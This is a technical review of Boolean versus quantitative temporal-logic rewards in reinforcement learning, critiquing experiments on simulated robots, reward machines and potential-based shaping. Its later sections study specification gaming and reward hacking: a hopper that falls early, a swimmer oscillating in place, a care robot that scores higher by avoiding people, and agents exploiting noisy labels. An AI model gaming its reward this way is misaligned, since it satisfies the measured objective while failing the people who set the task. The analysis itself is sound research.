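Singh and Saha argue that soundness is irrelevant for a reward, because an agent can learn the same behaviour from a strict formula with negative scores as from a looser one with positive scores. This is reasonable when the scores differ only by a constant added to every trajectory, but the argument does not cover scores that rank trajectories differently. Even a constant can matter if the reward arrives at every step and an episode can end early.

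One of Singh and Saha's experiments may have rewarded a robot for falling. They trained a one-legged hopping robot on four versions of a formula that required different amounts of forward movement. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the robot covered distances of 15.9 and 20.7 and stayed upright in all 100 tests. With thresholds of 1 and 2, it always fell. Singh and Saha say the higher thresholds forced it to jump so fast that it lost its balance, but it ended slightly behind where it started, and its scores on the environment's own reward were so low that it must have fallen almost immediately. A fall ends the episode in this environment, so a robot that receives a negative reward on every step can improve its total by falling as soon as possible.

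### Five semantics on six simulated robots

Singh and Saha's main experiment compared five quantitative rewards and no Boolean one. They trained six simulated robots with soft actor-critic and rewarded each step with the formula's score over the most recent steps. The hopper's formula required its speed to exceed 0.5 at some point within 15 steps, and its height and tilt to stay within limits for 20 steps. The half-cheetah, a running robot that cannot fall over, had only a speed requirement. The table gives the average distance covered in 100 tests. SoftMax in the table is Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure.

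| Robot | Minimum | AGM | LSE | SoftMax | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half-cheetah | 308 | 406 | 112 | 471 | 542 |
| hopper | 12.1 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 0.3 | 38.6 | 85.0 |
| walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −4.5 | 18.7 |
| swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 26.8 |

Robots trained on SSS travelled furthest in all six environments. They also met the safety condition in at least 99 of 100 tests wherever there was one, so the loss of soundness did not make them unsafe. But this is not a hard test of safety, because a fall ends the episode for the hopper, ant, walker and humanoid, and they lose any future reward under every semantics.

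The formulas required a modest speed, not the greatest possible distance. Measured by standard robustness, the advantage of SSS mostly disappears.

| Robot | Trained on the minimum | Trained on SSS |
|---|---|---|
| half-cheetah | 7.30 | 12.04 |
| hopper | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| ant | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| walker | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| swimmer | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| humanoid | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Masking explains how the two tables can differ so much. The ant has to keep its height between 0.2 and 1, so the safety part of its score cannot exceed 0.4. Once its speed is more than 0.4 above the requirement, going faster cannot raise the minimum, but SSS continues to reward it. Agents trained on the minimum therefore did roughly what the formula required, while agents trained on SSS gained extra speed, which the designers wanted but had left out of the formula.

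The half-cheetah's formula has a single predicate, so the semantics differ only in how they treat time. Under the standard rules, the score for "eventually fast" is the highest speed in the last few steps. Under SSS, it is close to the average speed, and average speed multiplied by time is distance. Judging the robots by distance therefore favours SSS, much as judging by robustness favoured the robustness agents of Li and colleagues.

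The standard rule can go wrong, as it did with the swimmer. The robot trained on the minimum had the same average robustness as the one trained on SSS but finished behind its starting point. Its formula required only a brief burst of forward speed every 15 steps, which a robot can achieve by moving back and forth.

The distances for the other semantics are less reliable, for several reasons:

- Singh and Saha chose the parameters of SSS by testing them on these robots, but took the parameters for LSE and SoftMax from earlier papers. They set LSE's β to 1, which allows an error of up to 3.0 for a minimum over 21 steps, several times larger than the margins in most of these tasks. Aksaray and colleagues used 50.
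- Their code for AGM may contain a mistake. At the start of a recorded hopper run, the three predicates scored −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90, and they report an AGM score of −2.01. By the formula they print, AGM can never be lower than the worst part.
- They do not report how many times they trained each robot. They give two distances for the half-cheetah trained on SSS for a million steps, 542 in the main comparison and 416 in a test of longer training. The second figure is below the 471 of SoftMax.

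The large gaps on the ant and the humanoid would probably remain if the competitors were better tuned, but the ranking on the half-cheetah could change if Singh and Saha repeated the training.

### Scoring short windows

A designer also has to decide which part of the trajectory each reward should be based on. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's bounded horizon nominal robustness (BHNR) is meant for formulas that begin with "always" or "eventually". It removes that outer operator and divides the trajectory into windows. The reward for each step is the robustness of the remaining formula from that step to the end of its window. The agent therefore cannot learn from a window until the window ends, but each step gets its own reward.

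Suppose the formula is "always, eventually near", the window has four steps, and "near" scores −3, −1, 0.5 and −2. BHNR rewards each step with the best score from that step to the end of the window, which gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2. The first two steps therefore get credit for leading to the goal. The last step is penalised for moving away, even though it might have been the start of a sensible trip elsewhere, because the method doesn't count anything after the window. This is one reason BHNR has difficulty with tasks that an agent must repeat forever.

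Balakrishnan and Deshmukh compared BHNR with hand-made rewards on two tasks. In the first, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. The hand-made reward was 1 while the pole was within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. An agent could keep receiving the reward of 1 while the cart drifted slowly sideways, as long as the episode ended before the cart passed the 2-unit limit. The formula for BHNR allowed only 2 degrees and 0.5 units, and required the cart to slow almost to a stop at some point.

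Early in training, the BHNR agent balanced the pole for longer than the agent with the hand-made reward. Both used the same learning algorithm, and episode length is a fair measure for both. But the formula was also stricter than the hand-made reward, so the improvement may come from keeping the pole closer to vertical and the cart closer to the centre. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh scored each part of the formula between 0 and 1 and multiplied the scores, so improving any part raised the total unless another part was at 0. BHNR therefore did not use the minimum in this test either.

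On the second task, a simulated drone had to come within 5 centimetres of a target in 5 seconds without rotating too fast. This time BHNR used the standard minimum and maximum. The window was 100 steps of 5 milliseconds each, or half a second, which was a tenth of the time the formula allowed. The reward for each step therefore depended on how close the drone came to the target during, at most, the next half second.

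Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report that the drone trained on BHNR learned faster and reached a higher normalised reward. They had to normalise the two rewards because their scales were very different, and this makes the final heights of the curves hard to compare. The curves also do not show how often either drone reached its target. In neither task did they test a Boolean reward or the robustness of the whole trajectory, so the experiments do not show whether short windows solve the problem that motivated their use.

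*Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022) presents STLGym, a tool that automatically converts specifications into rewards. The paper reports that STLGym trains agents to satisfy specifications better than traditional approaches do. Tools like this make graded rewards easier to use, but the designer still needs to know which semantics the tool applies and how often it gives the reward.

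### How large the spread is

With the same formula, learning algorithm and length of training, the humanoid covered between 2.3 and 26.8 units of distance depending on the semantics. That is a twelvefold difference among rewards that are all quantitative. Poorly chosen parameters for LSE probably account for some of it, but the results for the minimum and SSS semantics still differ fourfold.

No semantics has a consistent place in the ranking. AGM was the worst measure in Varnai and Dimarogonas's experiment and the second best on Singh and Saha's humanoid. It also did well in motion planning, where software uses a model of the robot's motion to search for a path. Ahmad used it to plan a route for a wheeled robot that had to visit two regions and avoid an obstacle. The planner guided by AGM found a path that satisfied the specification, with a score of about 0.95, while the planner guided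 by the minimum stayed at about −0.35.

That success may not carry over to learning, and Ahmad did not test AGM as a reward. The thesis's learning experiments combine a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise with extra rewards computed by applying the minimum and maximum rules to a predicted trajectory. On a simulated lunar lander, this combination learned faster than ordinary PPO when the agent also had help from a previously trained policy.

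Berducci and colleagues counted successes directly, so their results are a better guide to the spread between semantics. On the driving task, the success rate was 32% with whole-trajectory robustness and 0% with BHNR. On the landing task, the rates were 0% and 49%, respectively.

If the experiment had included a Boolean agent that succeeded 20% of the time on both tasks, the Boolean reward would have looked worse than whole-trajectory robustness for driving and better for landing. Compared with BHNR, the reverse would have been true. A researcher who tested only one of the two quantitative rewards could therefore have reached either conclusion on either task, depending on which one they used. A comparison with a Boolean reward applies only to the semantics, parameters and timing of the quantitative reward tested, and a claim about quantitative rewards in general requires testing several of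 them, tuned with equal care.

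## Can Boolean rewards be made dense without grading satisfaction?

Boolean rewards also vary, but in most experiments that use one, the agent earns it only by completing the task. Adalat and Belardinelli present quantitative monitors as a remedy for this sparsity. However, an automaton already tracks progress through the task without grading satisfaction. An agent can use this information to learn more from each action, and a designer can use it to reward progress.

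### Updating every machine state at once

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their tasks, an agent must fetch coffee in a small grid and deliver it to an office. Without the task's other rules, the reward machine needs three states, "no coffee", "carrying" and "delivered", and gives a reward of 1 for the delivery.

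Suppose the agent wanders into the office without coffee. An ordinary Q-learning agent receives 0 and learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. If it had been carrying coffee, the same step would have earned 1. The reward machine contains everything needed to work this out, so QRM updates the agent's estimates for every machine state u after each step:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)]

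Here s is the agent's position, a is its action, s′ is its new position and α is the learning rate. The reward r and next machine state u′ are those the machine would have produced from u. The maximum is over the next action a′. The table shows the update when the agent steps east into the office without coffee, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0.

| Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward | New estimate for "east" |
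|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee (the actual state) | no coffee | 0 | 0 |
| carrying | delivered | 1 | 0.5 |
| delivered | episode already over | none | no update |

When the agent first picks up coffee, it will already have learned something about where to deliver it. The imagined experience is accurate because the machine state does not affect how the agent moves. For the same reason, the method still converges to an optimal policy in a finite environment if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

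Toro Icarte and colleagues later proposed a simpler version of QRM called CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines). QRM learns a separate value function for each machine state, whereas CRM learns a single function that takes the machine state as an input. The two are identical when the agent stores its estimates in a table. CRM works with any algorithm that can learn from experience its current policy did not produce. This excludes PPO, which many of the experiments with monitors and CyclER used.

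Neither method changes the reward. The agent still earns 1 only for finishing, but more of the experiences it learns from contain that 1.

Their hierarchical method, HRM, does add rewards. It trains one policy for each transition between machine states, and a higher-level policy chooses which transition to attempt. Each lower-level policy gets a bonus for causing its own transition, so it gets feedback long before the whole task is done. But these policies ignore what comes next. If the grid has two coffee machines, HRM goes to the nearer one even when using the other would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

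### How much these methods help

In the 2018 experiments, QRM learned to solve four office tasks optimally, while ordinary Q-learning had not found optimal policies after about 50,000 steps. The later experiments included a harder test, in which a half-cheetah robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. The reward machine gave 1,000 for each lap, and each method had 20 training runs. By the end of training, CRM averaged about 9 laps and HRM about 6. HRM's robot reached each point at full speed and overshot, while CRM's learned to brake first. DDPG, the learning algorithm that CRM and HRM built on, did no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, although it had the same reward and access to the machine state.

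The ranking reversed when the robot had to pass four intermediate points and reach a fifth, with a reward only at the last. HRM reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM took 120 steps in its better runs and was unreliable. Reinterpreting experience helps only if the agent sometimes does something that would have earned a reward in another machine state. On the lap task, a robot heading for one point may happen to reach the other, but on the second task it can earn the reward only at the distant end point.

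These gains are in samples, not computing time. On ten tasks in a grid modelled on Minecraft, training took an average of 1.3 minutes with Q-learning, 49 with CRM and 62 with HRM. The extra time matters little if the samples come from a physical robot, but it could cancel the benefit in a fast simulator.

### Potential-based shaping

A designer can also add rewards for progress. The risk is that the agent will learn to collect the added rewards instead of doing the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving every state a number Φ, its potential, and changing the reward for each step to

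r′ = r + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In the discounted sum over an episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, the only term left is −Φ(starting state). This term is the same for every policy, so policies rank the same under the shaped reward as under the original, even in random environments.

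Camacho and colleagues compute the potentials from the reward machine alone. They pretend that the agent can choose any transition of the machine, calculate the best discounted reward v available from each machine state, and set Φ to −v. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, v is 1 while the agent is carrying coffee and 0.9 before that. The full version of the task also has decorations, and breaking one makes the reward for delivery impossible to earn, so v is then 0.

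| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| any other step without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| picking up the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| any other step with coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| delivering the coffee | 1 | 2 |
| breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 |

The reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration does not distort the ranking, though it looks like a mistake. An agent that breaks one on its first step has a return of 0.9. An agent that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09 per step, for the same discounted total of 0.9. An agent that picks up the coffee on step 3 and delivers it on step 6 has a return of 1.49, which is 0.9 plus the original discounted reward of 0.59.

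The shaped reward is dense, but it contains no information about where the coffee is. Its benefit must come from changing which actions the agent tries early on. For Q-learning, shaping the reward with a potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the agent's initial value estimates. Toro Icarte and colleagues started all estimates at 2 in their grid experiments to encourage exploration, although no action in the coffee task is worth more than 1. Shaping makes the agent behave as if its estimates had started at 1.1 without coffee and 1 with it, so it spends less time correcting estimates that are too high.

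Camacho and colleagues ran each method 30 times in each of three environments. Shaping made QRM learn faster in the office and Minecraft grids but not in Water World, where an agent touches moving coloured balls in a given order and a neural network estimates the action values. Toro Icarte and colleagues also found that shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grids, but on ten Water World tasks it made every method worse. Camacho and colleagues call their result counter-intuitive and do not settle on an explanation. A possible explanation is that a new network's estimates are usually close to 0, so subtracting 0.9 or 1 from them would make untried actions look worse than they are.

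### Stage rewards without a potential

A simpler way to make a Boolean reward dense is to give the agent a larger reward per step at each later stage of the task. These rewards do not cancel out over an episode. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, tried this on a cart that had to balance a pole, visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The cart received 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B.

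In some of the ten training runs, the cart reached A and stayed on the left, for a total reward of about 800. Runs that completed the full task earned about 3,000, but an agent already earning 2 per step had to risk dropping the pole to discover the reward of 10. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added another true-or-false formula that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row. All ten runs then reached about 3,000.

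They also used a reward machine for a grid task in which the agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, 12 × 12, five agents with the machine averaged a reward of 0.98 and five ordinary PPO agents averaged 0.20, about what one success and four failures would give. On a 7 × 7 grid, both groups averaged 0.97. The policy also received the machine's state as input, so the memory this provided may explain some of the gap on the large grid. Still, true-or-false events were enough to make the agent reliable.

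### Automaton progress against distance

The automaton cannot guide an agent between transitions. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, tested how much this matters. A symbolic automaton has inequalities on its transitions, such as "x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4", so software can measure how far the agent is from triggering each one. They compared four rewards:

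- a sparse Boolean reward for reaching an accepting state
- the same reward with a potential based only on the automaton's state, a method from earlier work by Lavaei and colleagues
- the same reward with a potential equal to the estimated distance left to travel, through all the remaining regions
- the robustness reward of Aksaray and colleagues

The agents used Q-learning on grids where 10% of moves slipped sideways. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained each agent with five random seeds and measured how often its policy satisfied the specification.

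On a 6 × 6 grid, the agent had to reach one corner within 15 steps. The distance potential reached a 100% success rate fastest, and robustness was second but unstable. The automaton potential did exactly as well as the sparse reward, because it adds no information until the agent triggers a transition.

The gap was larger on a 25 × 25 grid, where the agent had to visit three corner regions in order. The second region is at least 19 moves from the first, and the third is 19 more from the second. Neither Boolean version learned anything useful in 50,000 training iterations, while the agent with the distance potential found satisfying trajectories relatively quickly.

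Automaton shaping can be worse than no shaping. On a 16 × 16 grid with walls, the agent could reach region D through C, or through A and then B. The route through C has fewer transitions, so the automaton potential favoured it, but the walls made it the harder route. The sparse Boolean reward did well because it treats both routes equally. The distance potential also did much better than the automaton potential, although it ignores walls too.

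There are no robustness results for the two larger tasks because Aksaray and colleagues' method stores recent positions as part of the state, and the number of possible histories became too large. The missing results are therefore not evidence against graded rewards.

Balakrishnan and colleagues state that their shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but they set the potential to 0 only in accepting states. When an episode runs out of time, the remaining distance stays in the total as a penalty, so a less reliable policy can score higher. Suppose success earns 10. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise ends at distance 10 scores 6 − 4 = 2, while one that succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise ends at distance 1 scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode would fix this. The flaw probably mattered little on the small grid, where the agent could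 succeed almost every time.

### Numeric reward machines

Levina, Pappas and colleagues compared a shaped Boolean reward with two distance-based rewards in *Numeric Reward Machines*. Their agents had to visit one, two or three objects in order on a 41 × 41 grid without obstacles.

| Machine | Reward |
|---|---|
| Boolean | 1 for finishing, plus Camacho and colleagues' shaping when used with CRM |
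| numeric–Boolean | 0.1 for each step that brings the agent closer to the next object, 1,000 for finishing |
| numeric | minus the distance to the next object, on every step |

Both distance-based machines learned faster than the Boolean one. One of them, the numeric–Boolean machine, uses the true-or-false event "the distance decreased", so the agent needed information about distance but not a real-valued reward. On maps with one object of each type, this machine also outperformed the numeric one.

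The size of the rewards may account for part of the lead. Levina and colleagues took their learning settings from Toro Icarte and colleagues, whose value estimates started at 2. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 40 steps away is worth 0.015, and a reward of 1,000 is worth about 15. An agent that has found a route to the larger reward will therefore keep using it, while one that has found a route to the smaller reward will still prefer untried actions, even after shaping lowers their starting values to about 1. A fairer test would have given the Boolean machine a final reward of 1,000 too. This objection does not apply to the one-object task, where the numeric machine had a final reward of 0 and still learned faster than the Boolean machine.

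Both distance-based rewards can also change which behaviour is best. In the worst case for the numeric–Boolean machine, the agent stands between two objects of the same type, and every step brings it closer to one of them. Walking back and forth forever is then worth 0.1/(1 − γ), or 1 when γ = 0.9. The reward for finishing must be larger than that, and at 1,000 it is far larger.

With the numeric machine, the agent found the shortest path to a single object, but on longer tasks it settled on worse behaviour until Levina and colleagues raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for two objects and 100,000 for three. They leave the cause to future work, but the reward suggests an explanation. Suppose the agent is next to object A, and B is 20 steps beyond A. If the agent steps back and forth beside A, its distance from A alternates between 2 and 1, and its discounted total is about −15. If it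 touches A and walks to B, the penalties are based on the distance from B instead, and the discounted total is about −101. With no reward for finishing, the agent does better by never touching A. A Boolean machine with potential-based shaping does not have this problem.

### Do reward machines beat signal temporal logic?

Levina and colleagues write that reward machines have advantages over rewards specified in signal temporal logic. They cite *RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023), which presents a tool that turns specifications in a runtime monitoring language into rewards. The experiment behind the claim used only one environment, the pendulum, and trained PPO agents on four rewards in episodes of 200 steps.

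| Reward | When the agent receives it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMLGym: 1 if the pendulum is within 0.5 radians of upright, otherwise −1 | every step | return of about 130 before 250,000 steps |
| robustness of "eventually always within 0.5 radians" | every step | about the same |
| the environment's own reward | every step | return of about 130 at 300,000 steps |
| the same robustness | end of episode | worse than the other three |

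The RMLGym reward beat robustness only when the agent received robustness once per episode. When the agent received each reward at every step, the two performed about equally well. The experiment therefore supports frequent rewards over infrequent ones, but does not show that reward machines are better than signal temporal logic. It hardly tests reward machines, since the RMLGym specification checks a single angle at each step and has no progress to track.

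The result is more useful as a comparison between Boolean and graded rewards. Unniyankal and colleagues list the lack of quantitative rewards as a limitation of their tool, but it did not noticeably hurt the agent's performance here. Adalat and Belardinelli's 27-point gap on the pendulum came with a Boolean predicate that had no tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the gap disappeared. The formulas also differed, since the robustness reward had an "eventually" that the RMLGym specification lacked. The learning algorithm made a much larger difference than the choice between these two rewards. With the RMLGym reward, the algorithms SAC and TD3 reached a return of 150 in under 20,000 steps.

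### Which comparisons include a dense Boolean reward

Only a few experiments compare a graded reward with a Boolean one that gives feedback before the task is complete.

| Experiment | Boolean feedback | Graded feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues, three regions | potential from the automaton | potential from distances | only the graded agent learned |
| Levina and colleagues | potential from the reward machine | distance at every step | graded agents learned faster, but had larger final rewards on longer tasks |
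| Shah and colleagues (2024), buttons | credit for each transition | the same credit, plus progress towards the next transition | 0 rounds per episode against 0.42 |
| Unniyankal and colleagues, pendulum | 1 or −1 at every step | robustness at every step | about equal |

Aksaray and colleagues' step-counting reward also gave their Boolean agent some feedback along the way. The SPECTRL and DiRL experiments had no purely Boolean agent, since even DiRL's reward machine baselines used continuous rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli's Boolean monitors had no reward shaping, so on tasks with a distant goal, any advantage over them may be partly due to their sparse rewards.

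Shaping would not have closed every gap, since credit from the automaton failed when transitions were far apart. A distance-based reward also uses the distance to the next goal, which the Boolean agent never receives. A designer could supply much of this information with extra true-or-false predicates, such as "within 10 cells of the goal" and "within 5 cells", so that the automaton changes state several times as the agent approaches. None of these experiments gave the Boolean agent such predicates. The closest is Levina and colleagues' "the distance decreased", and the agents that received it learned about as well as those rewarded with the distance itself.

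## What do the experiments show about specification gaming?

Distances and extra predicates can help an agent satisfy its formula sooner, but they do not guarantee that it will do what the designer wanted, because the formula may not fully describe that. An agent can go wrong in three ways, which the experiments do not always distinguish. It may fail to learn the formula. It may raise its training reward without satisfying the formula, as the robot parked between two buttons would. Or it may satisfy the formula without doing what the designer intended, like the robot that touches the edge of the goal region and drives off.

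| What happens | Training reward | Satisfaction probability | Intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent does not learn the formula | low | low | not done |
| the reward rises without satisfaction | high | low | not done |
| the agent satisfies the formula but not the intention | high | high | not done |

Measuring satisfaction probability can reveal the first two failures but not the third. Telling the first two apart also requires a plot of the training reward.

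For tasks that end, a plain Boolean reward rules out the second failure, since the agent earns nothing unless it satisfies the formula. A quantitative reward, or a Boolean reward with partial credit for progress, still allows it. No reward computed from the formula can rule out the third failure.

Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, specification gaming can be either of the last two failures, depending on whether the "stated objective" that the agent meets is the reward or the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues give reward hacking as one motive for DiRL and describe it as optimising the reward without achieving the goal. If the goal is the formula, reward hacking is the second failure, and satisfaction probability is the right test for it.

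### What the experiments measured

Most of the main studies judged their agents by the formula itself or by something close to it.

| Study | Evaluation measure | Independent of the formula? | Separate check for unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, simulated arm | robustness | no | none reported |
| Li and colleagues, toaster | success in ten trials on the robot | apparently | the trials themselves |
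| Aksaray and colleagues | satisfaction probability, expected robustness | no | none reported |
| Jothimurugan and colleagues, SPECTRL and DiRL | satisfaction probability | no | none reported |
| Shah and colleagues | accepting visits, second reward | visits are not | sample trajectories in FlatWorld |
| Berducci and colleagues | share of episodes that were safe and reached the target | no | safety and success counted separately |
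| Adalat and Belardinelli | completion score hidden from the agent | partly | none reported |
| Singh and Saha | distance covered, robustness | distance is | safety counted over 100 tests |

SPECTRL's and DiRL's high success rates are good evidence that the agents learned their formulas, but no evidence against gaming. A robot that does the task as intended and one that exploits a gap in the formula would both satisfy the formula almost every time, so we couldn't tell them apart by a satisfaction probability of 99%.

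DiRL's definition of satisfaction leaves room for specification gaming. An infinite trajectory satisfies a specification if some initial part of it does. A robot told to reach a room while avoiding an obstacle therefore succeeds once it reaches the room safely, even if it drives into the obstacle a second later. The same crash would violate the formula "eventually near, and always clear". Both versions are reasonable translations of "get there without hitting anything", and a designer who picked the wrong one would not find out from the satisfaction probability.

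The toaster experiment had a larger gap between the formula and the task, because Li and colleagues did not track the bread. Their formula covers only the arm and the gripper. The arm must never hit the table or the toaster and must eventually reach the slot, and the gripper must stay closed until then and open afterwards. A robot that made these motions without any bread would satisfy the formula. During training, they removed the toaster and let the arm pass through the space where it would have been, with a penalty that grew with depth. Robustness alone could not have shown whether the robot could make toast, so the ten trials on the real robot were a better test.

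Adalat and Belardinelli hid their completion score from the agents, but a hidden score can still miss the same failures as the formula. In Bipedal Walker, the robot is supposed to reach the end of the map. It does not observe its position, so the formulas require only that it stay upright and move at about 1 metre per second. The completion score is the average of the same two quantities on the last step of the episode. A robot that stood still for most of an episode could score 100% by walking properly at the end.

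Shah and colleagues plotted sample trajectories of their FlatWorld agents, including some that made no accepting visits. One such agent, trained on the unshaped Boolean reward plus the bonus regions, had settled in a corner, where the random part of its policy would move it around the least. It failed the task but had found a good way to collect bonuses, which the count of accepting visits alone would not reveal.

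### Which failures have occurred

The evidence for the known cases varies a lot in quality.

| Case | Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| arm trained on a discrete reward for three goals (Li and colleagues) | formula not learned | observed |
| agents that stay in the bonus regions (Shah and colleagues) | formula not learned, though finishing paid more | observed |
| cart that stays in the first region (Gómez Ruiz and colleagues) | task not learned, though finishing paid more | observed |
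| robustness agents on endless tasks (Shah and colleagues) | reward without satisfaction | reported, but without plots of the training reward |
| hopper that falls at once (Singh and Saha) | possibly reward without satisfaction | inferred from its distance and scores |
| car that stops short of the flag (Adalat and Belardinelli) | reward without satisfaction | predicted from the reward |
| swimmer that ends behind its starting point (Singh and Saha) | satisfaction without the intention | inferred from robustness and distance |

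The second and third cases are borderline because those agents raised their total reward without completing the task. I count them as failures to learn because a better learner would have completed the task, which earned a higher reward. In the next three cases, a better learner might do worse at the task.

The swimmer is the clearest example of the third failure. It scored as well on robustness as the swimmer trained on SSS, but it did not move forwards. The results show this only because Singh and Saha also measured distance, which is not part of the formula.

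A Boolean reward would not have closed this gap, because a swimmer that moves back and forth satisfies the formula and earns the full reward. SSS closed it by rewarding average speed. A graded reward can therefore bring behaviour closer to what the designer intended if the formula leaves out something that larger margins happen to encourage, in this case sustained speed.

### How avoiding the task can score higher than doing it

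Larger margins can also lead to behavior the designer didn't intend. For example, a care robot with the rule "always, if a person is within 1, eventually help" can satisfy it vacuously by never going near anyone.

Li and colleagues give the standard robustness of "if A, then B" as the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). If d is the distance to the person, "within 1" scores 1 − d, so its negation scores d − 1. At each step, the rule's score is therefore the larger of d − 1 and the best help score from that step onwards. "Always" takes the lowest of these scores over the episode.

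Suppose a robot moves from distance 10 to 5 to 0.2 and helps on the last step with a margin of 0.5. The three steps score 9, 4 and 0.5, so the robustness is 0.5. A robot that stays at distance 10 and never helps scores 9 on every step, so its robustness is 9.

| Robot | Distances | Best help score | Robustness | Boolean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps away | 10, 10, 10 | below 0 | 9 | 1 |
| approaches and helps | 10, 5, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
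| approaches but stops outside the limit | 10, 5, 1.2 | below 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| approaches and fails to help | 10, 5, 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The Boolean reward is the same for keeping away and helping, while the quantitative reward is 8.5 higher for keeping away. In general, a robot that comes within 1 cannot score more than its help margin, so keeping away scores higher whenever the robot can stay farther away than 1 plus that margin, which is 1.5 in this example.

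The tie under the Boolean reward holds only if helping always succeeds. If attempts to help succeed 90% of the time, helping has an expected reward of 0.9, while keeping away still has 1. A robot that starts far from everyone also gets the full reward in its first episode, so the reward does not encourage it to try anything else. Switching to a Boolean reward removes the large bonus for distance but does not give the robot a reason to help.

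These rankings follow from the definitions, not from experiments. Berducci and colleagues' landers that stayed safe but never reached their target look like the robot that keeps away, but unlike the robot, they did not satisfy their specification.

The toaster formula shows one way to prevent the problem. It requires that whenever the arm is in the slot, the gripper must be open from the next step on. An arm that never reached the slot would satisfy this rule vacuously, but another clause requires the arm to reach the slot eventually. Adding "eventually within 1 of a person" to the care robot's rule would have the same effect. The robustness of keeping away would fall to −9, while helping would still score 0.5. However, the robot would then have to seek people out, and it could not satisfy the formula on a day when nobody is there.

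Capping the scores reduces the bonus for staying away without changing the rule. On Adalat and Belardinelli's scale from 0 to 1, a robot that stays far enough away scores 1, the same as a robot that helps perfectly. If the robot's help scores only 0.75, staying away still scores higher, but by 0.25 instead of the 8.5 without the cap.

The SPECTRL language avoids this kind of vacuity by being less expressive. Every specification contains at least one "achieve", so a robot must reach some target to satisfy it, unless the target condition is already true at the start. But a condition after "ensuring" can refer only to a single state, so a designer cannot use it to require that the robot eventually help whenever somebody is near.

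### When the labels are wrong

So far, the predicates have been correct. In practice, software called the labelling function decides from cameras and other sensors whether the robot is near the goal or a traffic light is red. Its errors affect both kinds of reward.

Suppose a robot has the task "eventually near", where "near" means within 1 of the goal, and it stands still at distance 2. Without noise, "near" would score −1 at every step. If each distance reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single reading wrongly places the robot near the goal about 2.3% of the time. Over 50 steps, at least one reading does so in about 68% of episodes, and the robot gets the Boolean reward without moving. The quantitative reward is the highest of the 50 noisy scores, so it is positive in those same episodes, and it averages about 0.12 over all episodes. "Always" has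 the opposite problem because it uses the worst reading, which can make a safe robot appear to have crashed.

In this example the robot can exploit the errors just by waiting. Satisfaction probability would not reveal the problem if the researchers computed it from the same faulty readings.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a different case, in which the reward is correct but the agent has to guess how much of the task it has completed. In the simplest task, a robot on a grid must dig up gold and take it to a depot. It receives a reward of 1 for delivering gold, and the episode ends if it visits the depot without any. Each move reduces its reward by 0.05. The robot cannot tell gold from other minerals, but it has an estimate of the chance that each square contains gold.

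One method that Li, Chen and colleagues tested treats every dig as independent evidence. If a square has an estimated 60% chance of gold, the robot's belief that it has gold rises to 84% after a second dig there and 94% after a third. The belief should stay at 60%, because either every dig in that square produces gold or none does. The researchers observed that agents using this method usually exploited the error by digging in the same square repeatedly. Agents were penalized only for moving, so they could raise the estimate without penalty by digging again. Agents given a version of the method that treated repeated digs as adding no evidence coped much better with errors.

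This is direct evidence that agents exploit labelling errors, but it is not quite specification gaming. The robot's estimate of its progress rose while its true reward stayed low. A later paper, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), explains why the distinction matters. It assumes that the agent receives the true rewards during training, and proves that label quality then has no effect on which behaviour is optimal, although bad labels make good behaviour harder to learn. In the example with the noisy distance sensor, by contrast, the errors enter the reward, so standing still can become the best policy.

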